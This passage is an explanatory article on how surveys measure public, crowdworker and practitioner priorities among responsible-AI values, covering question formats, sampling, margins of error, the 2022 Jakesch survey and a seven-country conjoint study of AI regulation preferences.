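# Surveys of people's value priorities for responsible AI, and their limits

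## How surveys measure what people value

In a survey of value priorities for responsible AI, people indicate how much weight AI systems should give to safety, privacy, fairness, transparency and similar values. Companies, universities and governments run these surveys to learn whether the general public, the people who build AI systems, and the crowdworkers who label data for them through online platforms want different things. Most of the method is older than AI. Psychologists developed it to study the values that guide people's lives, pollsters refined the wording of questions, and market researchers added ways to make people choose between products.

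### Values, preferences and attitudes

A value is something a person holds to be important as a guide to action, such as honesty or fairness. A preference is narrower, since it is a liking for one option over another, such as one chatbot reply over a second. An attitude is a favourable or unfavourable view of a particular thing, such as face recognition at airports. In *A Proposal for Measuring Value Orientations across Nations*, the psychologist Shalom Schwartz (2023) describes values as beliefs with strong feelings attached. They concern desirable goals, hold across situations and serve as standards for judging actions and policies. People also order their values by importance, and Schwartz argues that this order guides action because almost anything a person does serves some values and works against others. Going to church, for example, may express tradition and conformity but leave less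 room for pleasure and excitement.

Pollsters have often tried to infer values from opinions, and Schwartz gives a case where this went wrong. A widely used question by the political scientist Ronald Inglehart classifies people as "materialists" or "postmaterialists" according to the goals they choose for their country. Replacing the goal "fighting rising prices" with "creating more jobs" substantially changes the number of materialists. The jobs item yields more of them when unemployment is high, and the prices item yields more when inflation is high, though people's underlying values presumably did not change with the economy. The same opinion can also rest on opposite values. Someone who picks "protecting freedom of speech" as the country's main goal may be tolerant and open-minded, or may belong to an intolerant fringe group that fears the government.

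AI research takes a similar shortcut. Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, read 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and found that 79% neither defined nor described values, while 82% used preferences as a proxy for them. The first figure is rough, because the coders agreed about definitions only 75% of the time. Typically, a rater picks the better of two answers from a model, and developers then train the model on those choices. A choice may reflect a moral conviction or a preference for short sentences. Asking people directly how important a value is avoids this particular confusion.

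### The Schwartz Value Survey

The best-known instrument for asking people directly what they value is the Schwartz Value Survey. *A Repository of Schwartz Value Scales with Instructions and an Introduction* (Schwartz, 2021) describes how it works. Respondents read lists of abstract terms, 57 in all, each with a short explanation in brackets, such as "social justice (correcting injustice, care for the weak)". They pick the most and least important as guiding principles in their own lives. Using those picks as anchors, they rate the other terms on a scale from −1 (opposed to my values) through 0 (not at all important) to 7 (of supreme importance). Most people take 10 to 20 minutes.

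The list is based on Schwartz's theory of ten broad values, which include security, benevolence, power and self-direction. He derived them from people's bodily needs, their need to cooperate and what groups need to survive. The values form a circle in which neighbours are compatible and opposites conflict, so someone who prizes stimulation will tend to rate tradition low. Researchers can check new data against the circle, and the fit is often imperfect. Across 49 samples, all ten values were distinct in 30% and at least eight were distinct in 76%.

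Raw ratings need a correction before comparing people or groups, because some respondents rate nearly everything high and others stay in the middle of the scale. The correction subtracts each person's average rating from each of their ratings. If one person gives safety a 7 and averages 6.5 over the whole list, while another gives safety a 5 and averages 3, their corrected safety scores are +0.5 and +2. The second person puts safety further ahead of the other values, despite the lower rating. But if one group really cares more about every value on the list, subtracting the average erases that difference along with the differences in rating habits.

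Asking people about their abstract values also assumes that they hold those values in a form they can consciously report. Schwartz built a second instrument, the Portrait Values Questionnaire, for people who may not. Respondents read short descriptions of a person ("It is important to her to have a good time") and say how much that person resembles them. Schwartz compared the two instruments on a sample of Israeli students. Individuals' scores on the same value had a moderate to fairly strong correlation, between 0.44 and 0.70, while the sample's average ranking of the ten values correlated at 0.95. The group's order of priorities was therefore more consistent across the two methods than individuals' scores were.

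AI researchers borrowed Schwartz's format because it was a tested way to get people to rate abstract words, with an explanation beside each word and a record of use in more than 60 countries. In *How Different Groups Prioritize Ethical Values for Responsible AI*, Jakesch, Buçinca and colleagues (2022) adapted it to survey the American public, crowdworkers and AI practitioners. That record doesn't fully apply to AI surveys, however. Schwartz's respondents rate principles for their own lives, in no particular context, whereas respondents to an AI survey judge what a machine should be like, often in a named setting such as a bank or a clinic. Schwartz objects to Inglehart's question partly because people's goals for their country reveal their own values only indirectly, and the same objection applies to AI surveys. A person may demand privacy from a bank's software and care little about privacy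 otherwise. Schwartz's circle doesn't apply to AI values either, because it describes conflicts among human motives, so Jakesch and colleagues had to search the literature for pairs of AI values that might conflict.

### Where the list of AI values comes from

They also needed a different list of values. The usual source is a review by Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019), who hand-coded the terms in 84 documents containing ethical principles or guidelines for AI and grouped the codes under eleven principles.

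| Principle | Documents (of 84) | Some of the terms under this heading |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | 73 | explainability, communication, disclosure |
| Justice and fairness | 68 | equality, inclusion, non-discrimination, redress |
| Non-maleficence | 60 | safety, security, prevention of harm |
| Responsibility | 60 | accountability, liability, integrity |
| Privacy | 47 | personal or private information |
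| Beneficence | 41 | well-being, peace, common good |
| Freedom and autonomy | 34 | consent, choice, self-determination |
| Trust | 28 | trust |
| Sustainability | 14 | environment, energy |
| Dignity | 13 | dignity |
| Solidarity | 6 | social security, cohesion |

No principle appeared in all 84 documents, but the first five appeared in more than half and became the core of most later lists. The review is still the standard reference, and *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites it for the same convergence. To turn the list into a questionnaire, Jakesch and colleagues replaced "non-maleficence" and "beneficence", which people in pilot tests did not understand well, with "safety" and "social good". They dropped "trust" as too general and added "performance", which AI developers value but the ethics guidelines had not listed.

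The counts record what guideline writers chose to mention, and those writers were not representative of people worldwide. Private companies issued 19 of the documents and government agencies 18. The United States and the United Kingdom together accounted for 34. No African or South American country had issued one of its own. A value that matters a great deal to people outside these institutions could be missing from the list, and a survey built on the list would then be unable to detect it.

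Another complaint is that the agreement is partly verbal. Jobin and colleagues themselves noted that the documents diverged on what each principle means, why it matters, to whom or what it applies and how to put it into practice. Under "transparency", some writers wanted companies to publish source code, others to admit the limits of their systems, and others to disclose their investments in AI. Mittelstadt (2019), in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, calls fairness and dignity "essentially contested concepts", meaning that people can sincerely and reasonably interpret them in conflicting ways, and warns that shared words can hide disagreement on principle. For example, a lending system that approves men and women at the same rate may still wrongly reject a larger share of the women who would have repaid than of the men, so two people who both rate fairness "extremely important"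 can disagree about whether the system is fair.

In *The Role and Limits of Principles in AI Ethics*, Whittlestone, Nyrup and colleagues (2019) also question whether different organisations reached the same principles independently, since they may have read the same papers and copied one another. Whittlestone and colleagues still consider a shared list useful as a checklist and a starting point for standards. But official texts since then have not settled what the principles mean. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, revised its AI principles in May 2024 and named fairness among the democratic values that AI should respect, but it did not choose a criterion of fairness, as *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* points out.

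### What each kind of question can show

Once researchers have a list of values, they have to decide how people will respond to it. The quickest method is to ask people to pick a few values, such as the five most important of twelve. This takes seconds and requires some prioritizing, since nobody can pick everything. However, it doesn't show how people would rank the five they picked, or how much more they value their fifth choice than their sixth.

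It can also rank a value first that most people would not. In an invented case with 100 people and three values, sixty people rank A first, B second and C third, and forty rank B first, C second and A third.

| Question to the same 100 people | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which two matter most? | 60 | 100 | 40 |
| Which one matters most? | 60 | 40 | 0 |
| A or B? | 60 | 40 | – |

If 100 people each pick their two most important values, B could get 100 votes and A 60, even though those 60 people prefer A to B. Both results are accurate. Everyone puts B in their top two, but a majority would give it up for A if they had to choose. A headline saying that people "value B most" reflects only the vote count, which depends partly on the researcher's decision to ask for two picks instead of one.

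Rating scales avoid the limit on picks because people rate each value separately, for example from "not important" to "extremely important". Ratings also reflect strength of feeling, which can change which value has the higher average even when nobody's ranking of the three changes. If the sixty rate A at 5 and B at 4, and the forty rate B at 5 and A at 1, then B averages 4.4 and A 3.4. If the sixty instead rate B at 2 and the forty rate A at 3, A averages 4.2 and B 3.2. The averages are informative only if one person's step from 3 to 4 means about as much as another's, and there is no direct way to check that. Ratings also don't force people to choose between values. A person can call every value on the list extremely important, and many people come close to doing so when the list consists of widely admired words.

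Survey researchers have long argued over whether to have people rank values instead. Alwin and Krosnick (1985), in *The measurement of values in surveys*, compared the two methods and found that they put a sample's values in a similar order overall but differed in which values go together in people's answers. This fits Schwartz's comparison of his two instruments. A group's average order is fairly robust to the choice of method, while claims about types of people or links between values depend more on it.

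In trade-off questions, respondents choose which value should come first when two conflict, for example when protecting privacy makes a system less accurate. The argument for these questions is that real decisions involve such conflicts. Whittlestone and colleagues cite a British parliamentary committee which held that no AI system with a substantial effect on a person's life should be used unless it can fully explain its decisions. They note that some diagnostic systems outperform doctors but cannot meet that requirement. A respondent who rated both explanation and health benefits "extremely important" would have given no guidance on whether to use such a system.

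For *The Constitutional Coverage Trilemma in AI Governance* (2026), researchers asked 1,789 American adults to choose between five AI values in all ten possible pairs, showing each pair twice with the order reversed. The 1,649 people who remained after exclusions made the same choice both times for about 79% of pairs. They took nine seconds longer on pairs where they switched, which the researchers interpret as a sign that they valued the two options about equally. That is plausible, though a confusing scenario would also slow people down. A survey that asked each question only once would have recorded a priority even for the roughly one-fifth of pairs where people's choices were unstable. Trade-off questions also assume that the values conflict. Whittlestone and colleagues stress that many tensions come from current technology and may ease with better methods, so a choice of privacy over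 accuracy may no longer be relevant once the engineering problem behind it is solved.

Conjoint experiments, which come from market research, infer what people value from their choices between products. In *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (2026), respondents made eight choices, each between two hiring systems described by six attributes. One system might decide alone, wrongly reject about 10% of qualified applicants and give no explanation, while the other advises a human, wrongly rejects about 30% and gives a proper explanation. Because the attributes vary between comparisons, the researcher can work out how much each one affects people's choices without asking anyone about "transparency". Respondents also rated how acceptable each system was, since a forced choice cannot show that a person would refuse both. The results apply only to the attribute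 levels tested. If the error rates had been 10% and 12%, accuracy would probably have seemed to matter much less.

Carroll, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The User-first Approach to AI Ethics*, applied a closely related design, the discrete choice experiment, to the eleven principles from the 2019 review. Their 829 participants in the United States, China, Germany and Australia made eleven choices each between two AI systems, with four principles on display for each system. The analysis gives every principle k a weight β_k and assumes that a system's appeal is the sum of the weights of the principles it displays:

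V = β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + β₁₁x₁₁

where x_k is 1 if the system displays principle k and 0 if it does not. The probability that a person chooses system 1 over system 2 is then e^V₁ / (e^V₁ + e^V₂), and a computer finds the weights that best fit the choices people made. With solidarity fixed at zero as the baseline, privacy came out highest at 0.226, followed by justice and fairness at 0.176 and transparency at 0.155. Put into the formula, the privacy figure means that a system with privacy in place of solidarity, and otherwise the same, would win about 56 choices in 100. That is a modest lead for the top principle over the bottom one. The average also conceals a split, because the largest group, 47% of participants, showed no particular preference for any principle except responsibility. And the participants still reacted to brief labels such as "designed to be fair in operation", which, as the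 researchers concede, cannot sum up concepts this broad.

All of these formats confine people to the researcher's list. Pew Research Center's *Writing Survey Questions* describes an experiment that shows how much this matters. After the 2008 American presidential election, pollsters asked people which one issue had mattered most to their vote. Among those given five options, 58% chose the economy and only 8% gave an answer that was not on the list. Among those who answered in their own words, 35% named the economy and 43% gave an answer that was not among the five.

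Open-ended answers can therefore reveal values that a survey's designers didn't think to include, and sometimes why people hold them. But leaving a value out doesn't show that a person doesn't care about it. Someone who writes about accuracy and never mentions privacy may care a great deal about privacy but not have thought of it at the time. In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026) describe the answers they studied as "top of mind". Their two human coders also agreed only moderately on which values the answers expressed. Another limit is that many people skip open-ended questions, and those who answer may differ from those who don't. Pew Research Center's *Why do some open-ended survey questions result in higher item nonresponse rates* reports that between 3% and just over 50% of its panel members skip them, depending on the question.

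Whatever the format, researchers assume that people already have a priority to report, and are not forming one on the spot or answering out of politeness.

### Who answers

Even a well-written question gives misleading results if the wrong people answer it. In a probability sample, researchers select the participants instead of relying on volunteers, and every member of the population has a known, nonzero chance of selection. Pew's American Trends Panel, whose members answer surveys regularly, uses this kind of selection. The method is slow and expensive, and many of the people selected decline, so researchers also weight the answers to compensate for those who are missing.

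Quota-matched panels are cheaper than random samples. A survey company draws on people who have already signed up and fills quotas until the sample matches the census on chosen traits such as age, sex, race, region and income. Reports often call the result a "representative sample", but it is representative only on those traits. People who join online panels may be more at ease with computers than others of the same age and income, which could affect their answers about AI.

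A convenience sample consists of people who are easy to reach, such as workers on a crowdsourcing platform, readers of a social media post, or students. Carroll and colleagues recruited theirs through two online platforms. Such samples work well enough for experiments that compare two versions of a question, because participants are assigned to a version at random, but they are a weak basis for estimating what share of a country holds a view. Some designs fall between convenience and representative samples. *The Constitutional Coverage Trilemma in AI Governance* also used a platform, but recruited at least 100 people at each of five points on the political spectrum. This helps in comparing political groups, but it doesn't make the whole sample representative of the United States.

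Survey reports usually attach a margin of error to their percentages. For a share p among n respondents, the usual 95% margin is

1.96 × √(p(1−p)/n)

With p at 50%, the margin is 9.8 percentage points for 100 people, 4.9 for 400 and about 2.5 for 1,600, so halving it takes four times as many respondents. In the invented case above, the margin on the 60% who prefer A to B is 9.6 points, so the majority in the wider population could be as small as 50.4%. The margin is wider for differences between groups. For two separate groups of 400, each near 50%, it is about 6.9 points.

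Strictly, the formula applies only to simple random samples, in which everyone has the same chance of selection and each draw is independent of the others. Probability samples with weights usually need a wider margin. The formula has no firm basis for quota panels and convenience samples, though many reports print the figure anyway. The margin covers only random variation in who is selected. If panel members differ from everyone else, interviewing ten thousand of them instead of one thousand makes the estimate more precise but doesn't remove the bias. The margin also leaves out the effect of the question, which can be far larger. A random sample of 1,000 has a margin of about 3 points, but in Pew's election poll, the share of people naming the economy changed by 23 points when they answered in their own words instead of choosing from a list.

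## The case for large surveys of AI values

People who build AI systems choose between values, even when they think of those choices as technical. Jakesch and colleagues give the example of a team working on software that detects a disease. If the team sets it to catch as many cases as possible, it will also raise more false alarms, and more healthy people will face needless worry and tests. An engineer or product manager, rather than a patient, usually decides how many false alarms one extra detected case is worth.

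Supporters of large surveys argue that AI practitioners shouldn't rely on their own sense of what matters, because they are a small and unusual group and people in general overestimate how widely others share their views. They say only a large sample of the public can show whose priorities practitioners have missed. Jakesch and colleagues designed their 2022 survey to find out whether practitioners' priorities differ from other people's.

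### Why practitioners might misjudge the public

Women and Black people make up a smaller share of the AI workforce than of the population. Research on that workforce is also skewed. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026), a review of studies of practitioners, found that only 43% of the papers reported participants' gender and race. Many of those papers noted that they overrepresented Western, white and male participants, compared with both AI practitioners worldwide and the people AI systems affect.

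An unusual group could still decide well for others if its members knew how they differed, but psychological research gives reason to doubt that they would. Ross, Greene and House (1977), in *The "False Consensus Effect"*, ran four studies of how common people think their own responses are. In the first, participants read one of four short stories that ended in a choice, estimated what percentage of their peers would choose each option, and then said what they would do themselves. People who chose an option tended to give higher estimates of how common it was than people who rejected it. *False Consensus Effect*, by Zubrod, Berkessel and Kolozsvári, reviews the research that followed. Mullen and colleagues combined 23 studies in 1985 and found a moderate effect overall. In 2024, Furnas and LaPira found that lobbyists and journalists also thought public opinion resembled their own views, even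 though they have more reason than most people to follow it.

A person's own choice is weak evidence of what other people would choose, but someone who knows nothing else should give it some weight. Colleagues' opinions seem to add more evidence, but they add little if the colleagues have similar backgrounds. Here Jakesch et al. draw on standpoint theory, a school of philosophy which holds that people's social position affects what they notice and take for granted. In a group of similar people, a shared assumption is hard to spot because nobody disagrees with it.

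A few interviews with outsiders might reveal a disagreement, but they wouldn't show how common it is, particularly within a minority. A sample of 20 Americans that matched the census would include about three Black people. The public sample that Jakesch and colleagues analysed had 516 people, of whom about 15%, or roughly 77, were Black. Even with that many, the margin of error on a percentage for Black respondents alone is about 11 points.

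The survey doesn't test the argument's claim that practitioners misjudge the public's priorities. Jakesch and colleagues didn't ask practitioners to guess those priorities, so their results can show that the groups differ but not that practitioners are wrong about the difference. That claim rests on psychological research about other people and other topics.

### The design of the 2022 survey

Participants chose from 12 values: transparency, fairness, safety, accountability, privacy, autonomy, performance, inclusiveness, dignity, social good, sustainability and solidarity. Each came with a short explanation, which Jakesch and colleagues tested in four pilot studies with a total of 320 people. Pilot participants rated how well they understood each explanation and could comment on it. Besides the changes to "safety" and "social good", the researchers used the pilot results to settle on "human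 autonomy", so that participants wouldn't think of self-driving cars.

Each explanation had one sentence on what a system with the value does and another on what its developers do. A fair system, for example, "treats all people equally", and its developers make sure, as far as possible, that it doesn't reinforce biases or stereotypes. Participants read that the developers of a safe system anticipate and reduce physical, emotional and psychological harm.

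Two further pilots, with 340 people, helped to select the settings. The researchers began with 25 AI systems that people might meet in daily life, kept the ten that pilot participants understood most easily, and then picked two with high stakes and two with low stakes:

- A medical clinic predicts whether patients have a disease, and thousands of treatment plans change automatically as a result.
- A bank predicts whether applicants will repay a loan, and automatically rejects thousands of them.
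- A marketing company predicts which advertisements people will respond to.
- A streaming company predicts which films people will enjoy.

The survey had three tasks. Participants first picked the five values they considered most important for AI systems in general. They then rated seven of the 12 values (transparency, fairness, safety, accountability, privacy, autonomy and performance) on a five-step scale, each in one of the four scenarios. Finally, they answered five questions about what developers should do when two values conflict. The pairs were privacy and performance, privacy and fairness, performance and fairness, safety and autonomy, and safety and transparency.

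Each trade-off question explained why the values conflicted. In one, participants read that minimizing the collection of sensitive data might make a system's predictions less accurate, and then said whether developers should prioritize privacy or performance. They could express a strong or weak preference or say they were undecided. Other participants read the same conflict in reverse, with better predictions requiring more sensitive data. The researchers also randomized the order of the scenarios, values and conflicts, and flipped the order of the answer options for some participants. People may still favour whatever comes first, but random order spreads that advantage evenly over the options.

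No participant rated the same value in two scenarios, so comparing ratings of fairness at the bank and at the clinic means comparing different people. This is another reason the design needs a large sample.

The survey company Qualtrics recruited 743 members of the public to match the American census on gender, age, race, region and household income. Jakesch and colleagues gave the same survey to 755 crowdworkers and 175 practitioners. Of the practitioners, 156 answered an open call on Twitter and 19 came from internal mailing lists at a large technology company. After removing people who failed more than one attention check, the researchers had 516 members of the public and 140 practitioners to compare. With groups of that size, a difference of less than about nine points between two percentages near 50% could easily be due to chance.

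### What the public and practitioners put first

In the public sample, 76% of people put safety among their top five values, and more than 60% chose performance, privacy and accountability. Practitioners chose safety and performance less often than the public did, and fairness, inclusiveness, dignity and solidarity more often. They also spread their choices more evenly over the list.

The survey supports the claim that practitioners' priorities differ from the public's, but the two groups agree on four of the five values they most want AI systems to respect. Yamani, Baslyman and Ahmed (2025), in *Are We Aligned?*, took the figures from the published charts and found that practitioners' five most popular values were fairness, privacy, transparency, safety and accountability. The public's five were the same, except with performance in place of fairness.

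When participants rated values in a particular setting, all groups gave high ratings overall. Practitioners' ratings were lower on average, with especially clear gaps for privacy, safety and performance. Participants considered the values most important in the clinic and least important for film recommendations.

Most of the trade-off questions produced agreement. Majorities in all three groups put safety ahead of autonomy and transparency, and most respondents put privacy ahead of performance and fairness. Jakesch and colleagues suggest using such results to ask practitioners for a justification when they go against a widely held priority. They add that a majority view doesn't by itself show what developers ought to do.

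People disagreed most about whether to put performance or fairness first. The public split almost evenly, and practitioners leaned more towards fairness. With all groups combined, people favoured performance in the clinic and in film streaming, and fairness in banking and marketing. The stakes can't explain this pattern, because each pair includes one high-stakes and one low-stakes scenario. One possible explanation is that a wrong diagnosis harms a patient whether or not other patients get equal treatment, while a bank that treats people unequally denies some of them a loan. But the survey didn't establish people's reasons. The result is discouraging for anyone hoping to use a single ranking of values for all AI systems, because the order of these two values changed with the setting.

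Jakesch and colleagues worried that practitioners' priorities would end up in the systems they build. To look for signs of this, Yamani and colleagues gave the survey to 23 language models, mostly from 2024, and asked each question 50 times. The eight models with the most consistent answers picked the same top five values as practitioners. Each model's ranking of the 12 values correlated more strongly with practitioners' ranking (0.69 to 0.88) than with the public's (0.37 to 0.53).

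This is weaker evidence than it looks. On the rating task, three of the eight models were closer to the public than to practitioners, and on the trade-offs the models resembled both groups about equally. The models' top five values are also the five that appear in most AI ethics guidelines. Their training text probably includes such guidelines, so the models could have learned the list there without any influence from their developers' own values.

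### How to read the regressions

The average practitioner differs from the average member of the public in age, education, politics and much else. To separate these differences, Jakesch and colleagues used linear regression, a method that estimates how much an answer changes with one characteristic while the others stay the same. They ran one regression for each rated value. These are the main figures for fairness:

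| Characteristic | Change in fairness rating |
|---|---|
| Starting point: a white man from the public sample, rating the bank | 0.81 |
| Marketing instead of banking | −0.10 |
| Clinic instead of banking | (−0.031) |
| Streaming instead of banking | −0.18 |
| AI practitioner instead of member of the public | −0.057 |
| Woman instead of man | +0.05 |
| Black instead of white | +0.08 |
| More liberal political leaning | +0.056 |
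| Experience of discrimination | (+0.004) |

Brackets mark figures that are not statistically significant, meaning that gaps that large would arise by chance more than one time in twenty if the characteristic made no difference. Judging from the numbers, the scale runs from 0 to 1, with the five answers 0.25 apart. The starting point of 0.81 is therefore slightly above "very important", at 0.75.

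The predicted rating for another person is 0.81 plus the figures that apply. For a Black woman from the public sample rating the bank, it is 0.81 + 0.05 + 0.08, or 0.94, close to "extremely important". For a white male practitioner rating the streaming service, it is 0.81 − 0.18 − 0.057, or about 0.57. Most of the drop from 0.81 comes from the change of scenario. Being a practitioner lowers the predicted rating by less than a quarter of one step on the answer scale.

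These predictions are poor for individuals. Adjusted R² measures the share of variation in people's answers that a regression explains, with a small deduction for the number of characteristics it uses. It was 0.107 for fairness, so the regression left about 89% of the variation unexplained. It ranged from 0.058 (autonomy) to 0.139 (performance) across the seven ratings, and from 0.018 to 0.068 across the trade-off questions. The typical error in a predicted fairness rating was 0.244, or about one step on the rating scale.

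A real average gap between two groups can still be a poor guide to any one person's priorities. Suppose that a practitioner and a member of the public are alike in every other characteristic. If the unexplained variation followed a bell curve, the member of the public would rate fairness higher than the practitioner about 57 times in 100. A team could therefore easily contain practitioners whose priorities match the public's. Supporters of large surveys also see low explained variance as a reason to collect more data, because a small sample can't reliably detect a small average gap between groups whose members vary widely.

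### Gender, race, politics and discrimination

Women rated all seven values as more important than men did. Black respondents rated privacy, safety, performance and fairness higher than white respondents did, but the two groups' ratings of accountability, transparency and autonomy didn't clearly differ. In the trade-offs, women were more likely to put safety ahead of transparency, and Black respondents were more likely to put safety ahead of autonomy.

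Political leaning had the clearest connection with fairness. Liberal respondents were 10% more likely than conservatives to include fairness in their top five values and 15.5% more likely to choose it over performance. Jakesch and colleagues add in a later summary that conservatives tended to choose performance.

People who reported experiencing discrimination did not rate fairness as more important than others did, and were no more likely to choose it over performance. This surprised the researchers, who had expected personal experience to matter too. These respondents were more likely to choose fairness over privacy, and they rated performance slightly lower. A practitioner who assumed that people with experience of discrimination would want fairness above all would have been wrong about this sample, and a survey is a good way to discover such mistakes. However, the question relied on self-reports,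 and people may differ in what they count as discrimination.

Some of the smaller findings are probably flukes. The 12 regressions each tested 16 characteristics, for a total of 192 tests. Even if none of the characteristics had any effect, about ten tests would be statistically significant at the one-in-twenty level. The finding about women is fairly reliable because it points the same way for all seven values. The link between discrimination and lower ratings of performance is a single result that only just passed the threshold, and it needs a repeat study.

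Jakesch and colleagues then asked how much of the gap between practitioners and the public these differences could explain. Women made up 40% of the practitioner sample and 52% of the public sample, while Black respondents made up 2.2% of practitioners and 15% of the public. Together, the differences in gender and race makeup accounted for about 15% of practitioners' lower ratings.

A rough calculation for privacy shows where a figure like this comes from. Women rated privacy 0.04 higher than men, and the practitioners included 12 percentage points fewer women than the public, which lowers their average by about 0.005. Black respondents rated it 0.046 higher than white respondents, and the practitioners included about 13 points fewer Black respondents, which lowers their average by another 0.006. Together these differences explain 0.011 of the gap. A further 0.08 remains between practitioners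 and members of the public with the same characteristics, so gender and race account for about 12% of the total gap.

Politics explained more of the difference over fairness. About 52% of the practitioner sample called themselves liberal, compared with 26% of the public sample, and this gap accounted for about 27% of the difference in their views of fairness. After controlling for politics and the other characteristics, the practitioners' greater tendency to choose fairness over performance was no longer statistically significant.

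These shares weaken one common version of the argument for surveys, that practitioners' priorities are unusual mainly because so few of them are women or Black. Jakesch and colleagues suggest that a more diverse workforce might pay more attention to responsible AI values, but they estimate that about 85% of the gap in ratings would remain. Hiring also wouldn't obviously help with political differences, since few companies would want to recruit by party. A direct survey of the public avoids both problems.

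### Why practitioners chose fairness more often but rated it lower

Practitioners were more likely than the public to put fairness in their top five values, yet they rated it as less important than the public did. Picking exactly five values shows which ones a person puts ahead of others, while a rating also depends on how generously the person rates things in general. Practitioners gave lower ratings to nearly everything, so fairness could score lower with them than with the public and still be near the top of their own list. When Yamani and colleagues counted only the answer "extremely important", practitioners gave it most often to privacy, followed by fairness and autonomy, while the public gave it most often to privacy, safety and performance.

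Schwartz and *Two Short Measures of Values (TIVI and TwIVI)*, a guide to two short value questionnaires, recommend correcting for rating habits. The regressions in the 2022 survey leave out this correction, but the published figures allow a rough version. Practitioners rated the seven values 0.062 lower on average than otherwise similar members of the public did, and rated fairness 0.057 lower. Relative to each group's average, practitioners therefore rated fairness almost exactly as the public did.

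After the correction, practitioners no longer seem unconcerned about fairness, but they don't show the extra concern that their picks suggest. This may be partly because the regressions separate the effect of politics from that of being a practitioner, and many of the practitioners were liberals. People also made their picks for AI in general, whereas half of the scenarios in which they rated fairness were about advertisements and films, where it seemed less important to everyone. Finally, practitioners who left performance out of their picks had a place to fill, which could have led more of them to pick fairness.

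Practitioners' lower ratings are harder to interpret. Practitioners may just use the top of the scale less often, in which case their lower ratings wouldn't mean that they care less about responsible AI. But *Should ratings of the importance of personal values be centered?* shows that a person's average rating can carry information about their values, so practitioners might actually think that less is at stake. Jakesch and colleagues take the lower ratings at face value when they write that practitioners consider these values less important. The ratings alone can't show which explanation is right, so the evidence that practitioners have different priorities is stronger than the evidence that they are less concerned.

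### A larger survey in seven countries

Jakesch and colleagues surveyed only Americans and predicted that surveys outside the West would find sharper disagreement. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, provide a partial test. In December 2025 they surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States, with at least 2,000 in each country. The survey company Dynata recruited participants from online panels to match each country's population on age, gender and education.

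The survey contained a conjoint experiment about AI regulation. Respondents compared two proposed regulations at a time, and each proposal had three features:

- Its purpose was to strengthen either people's safety against AI harms or technological innovation in AI.
- Either government authorities or technology firms would develop it.
- It would apply at either the national or the international level.

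A computer combined the features at random. Each respondent compared nine pairs of proposals, three each about AI in the workplace, policing and warfare, after reading a short description of the possible benefits and risks in each area. They chose the proposal they preferred in each pair and rated both on a seven-point scale. This produced judgments of 256,302 proposals. Lundgren and Tallberg also registered their main hypotheses in advance, which makes it harder to present a chance finding as a prediction.

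The figures below show, in percentage points, how much changing one feature of a proposal changed the probability that people chose it. Brackets again mark results that are not statistically significant.

| Country | Safety instead of innovation | Government instead of firms | International instead of national |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | +22.2 | +5.2 | +3.4 |
| Germany | +21.0 | +5.7 | +4.2 |
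| United States | +16.8 | +2.8 | (+0.4) |
| South Africa | +14.2 | (−3.0) | +7.0 |
| Brazil | +9.3 | −2.6 | +4.6 |
| India | (+3.0) | (+1.6) | +5.4 |
| China | (+1.3) | +10.4 | −4.0 |
| All seven | +12.5 | +2.9 | +2.9 |

The preference for safety was by far the strongest result, and it was similar in all three areas, at 12.1 points for the workplace, 11.8 for policing and 13.7 for warfare. But it varied greatly between countries. It was weak in India and China, where it fell just short of statistical significance. Chinese respondents also preferred national to international regulation, the reverse of the overall result. These differences fit the prediction of sharper disagreement outside the West, though Brazil and South Africa were closer to the Western countries on safety.

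The overall figure of 12.5 points gives each country about the same weight, although India and China have most of the seven countries' combined population. Weighting the countries by population would lower it to about 5 points.

A sample this large can detect small effects. For all seven countries together, the margin of error on each figure is about one percentage point. Size helps less when the panel has few people from some groups. Few Indians with little education had joined the panel, so Lundgren and Tallberg gave some of them up to 17 times the weight of an average respondent. As a result, the estimate for safety in India is about as precise as an estimate from a sample a fifth the size of the American sample.

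With so many respondents, the researchers could also compare 1,632 people who had high education, high income and a professional or managerial job with 6,446 people who had none of the three. The preference for safety was 8.5 points weaker in the first group. The comparison was exploratory, and most people in the first group don't build AI. But AI practitioners often have the same advantages, so the result gives some support to the worry that people like them put less weight on safety than the public does.

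The forced choices also avoided a problem with the 2022 survey's ratings. Chinese respondents rated every proposal higher than people elsewhere did, which Lundgren and Tallberg attributed mainly to different habits in using the scale. Forced choices prevent this because respondents can't favour both proposals. But respondents couldn't express views on privacy, fairness or any other value outside the three features, and each feature had only two options.

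The order of the proposals also affected people's choices. People chose the first proposal about 56% of the time, whatever its features. By comparison, when two proposals differed in purpose, people chose the one for safety about 61% of the time. Random assignment kept the order from distorting the averages, but order affected choices more than whether governments or technology firms would write the rules.

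## The case that survey questions shape the values they record

Some political scientists and psychologists argue that many people have no priority to report until someone asks for one, so the wording, answer options and setting help create the answer. They see order effects, like the one in the seven-country survey, as a sign of this problem. Recruiting more people doesn't solve it, because they all answer the same questions.

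Some respondents have no opinion and pick an answer anyway, perhaps to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. Researchers call such an answer a non-attitude. Other respondents care about the subject but work out their answer on the spot, from whatever the question brings to mind. Their answer is a constructed preference, and it might have been different if the question had been worded differently.

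### Answers without opinions

The classic evidence for non-attitudes comes from American politics. Philip Converse's *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964) analysed interviews in which the same voters answered the same policy questions several times over four years. On a typical question, only about 13 people in 20 took the same side in two successive interviews, roughly two years apart, compared with the 10 in 20 expected if everyone had tossed a coin.

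People can change their minds in two years. But the respondents weren't simply careless, because their loyalty to a political party was far more stable than their view on any policy. Their answers about jobs and school desegregation were steadier than those about foreign aid, and the least stable were about the roles of government and private business in housing and utilities. Converse suspected that the typical respondent had never thought about that last issue before and would never think about it again outside an interview.

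A simple model shows how far this argument could go. Suppose that everyone either has a fixed opinion or answers at random between two sides, and call the share who answer at random r. Half of the random answerers will repeat their earlier answer by luck, so the share of people who give the same answer twice is

1 − r/2

If that share is 65%, then r is 70%. Converse tested a model of this kind, and it predicted the answers about housing and power almost perfectly. On other questions, some people also seemed to have really changed their minds.

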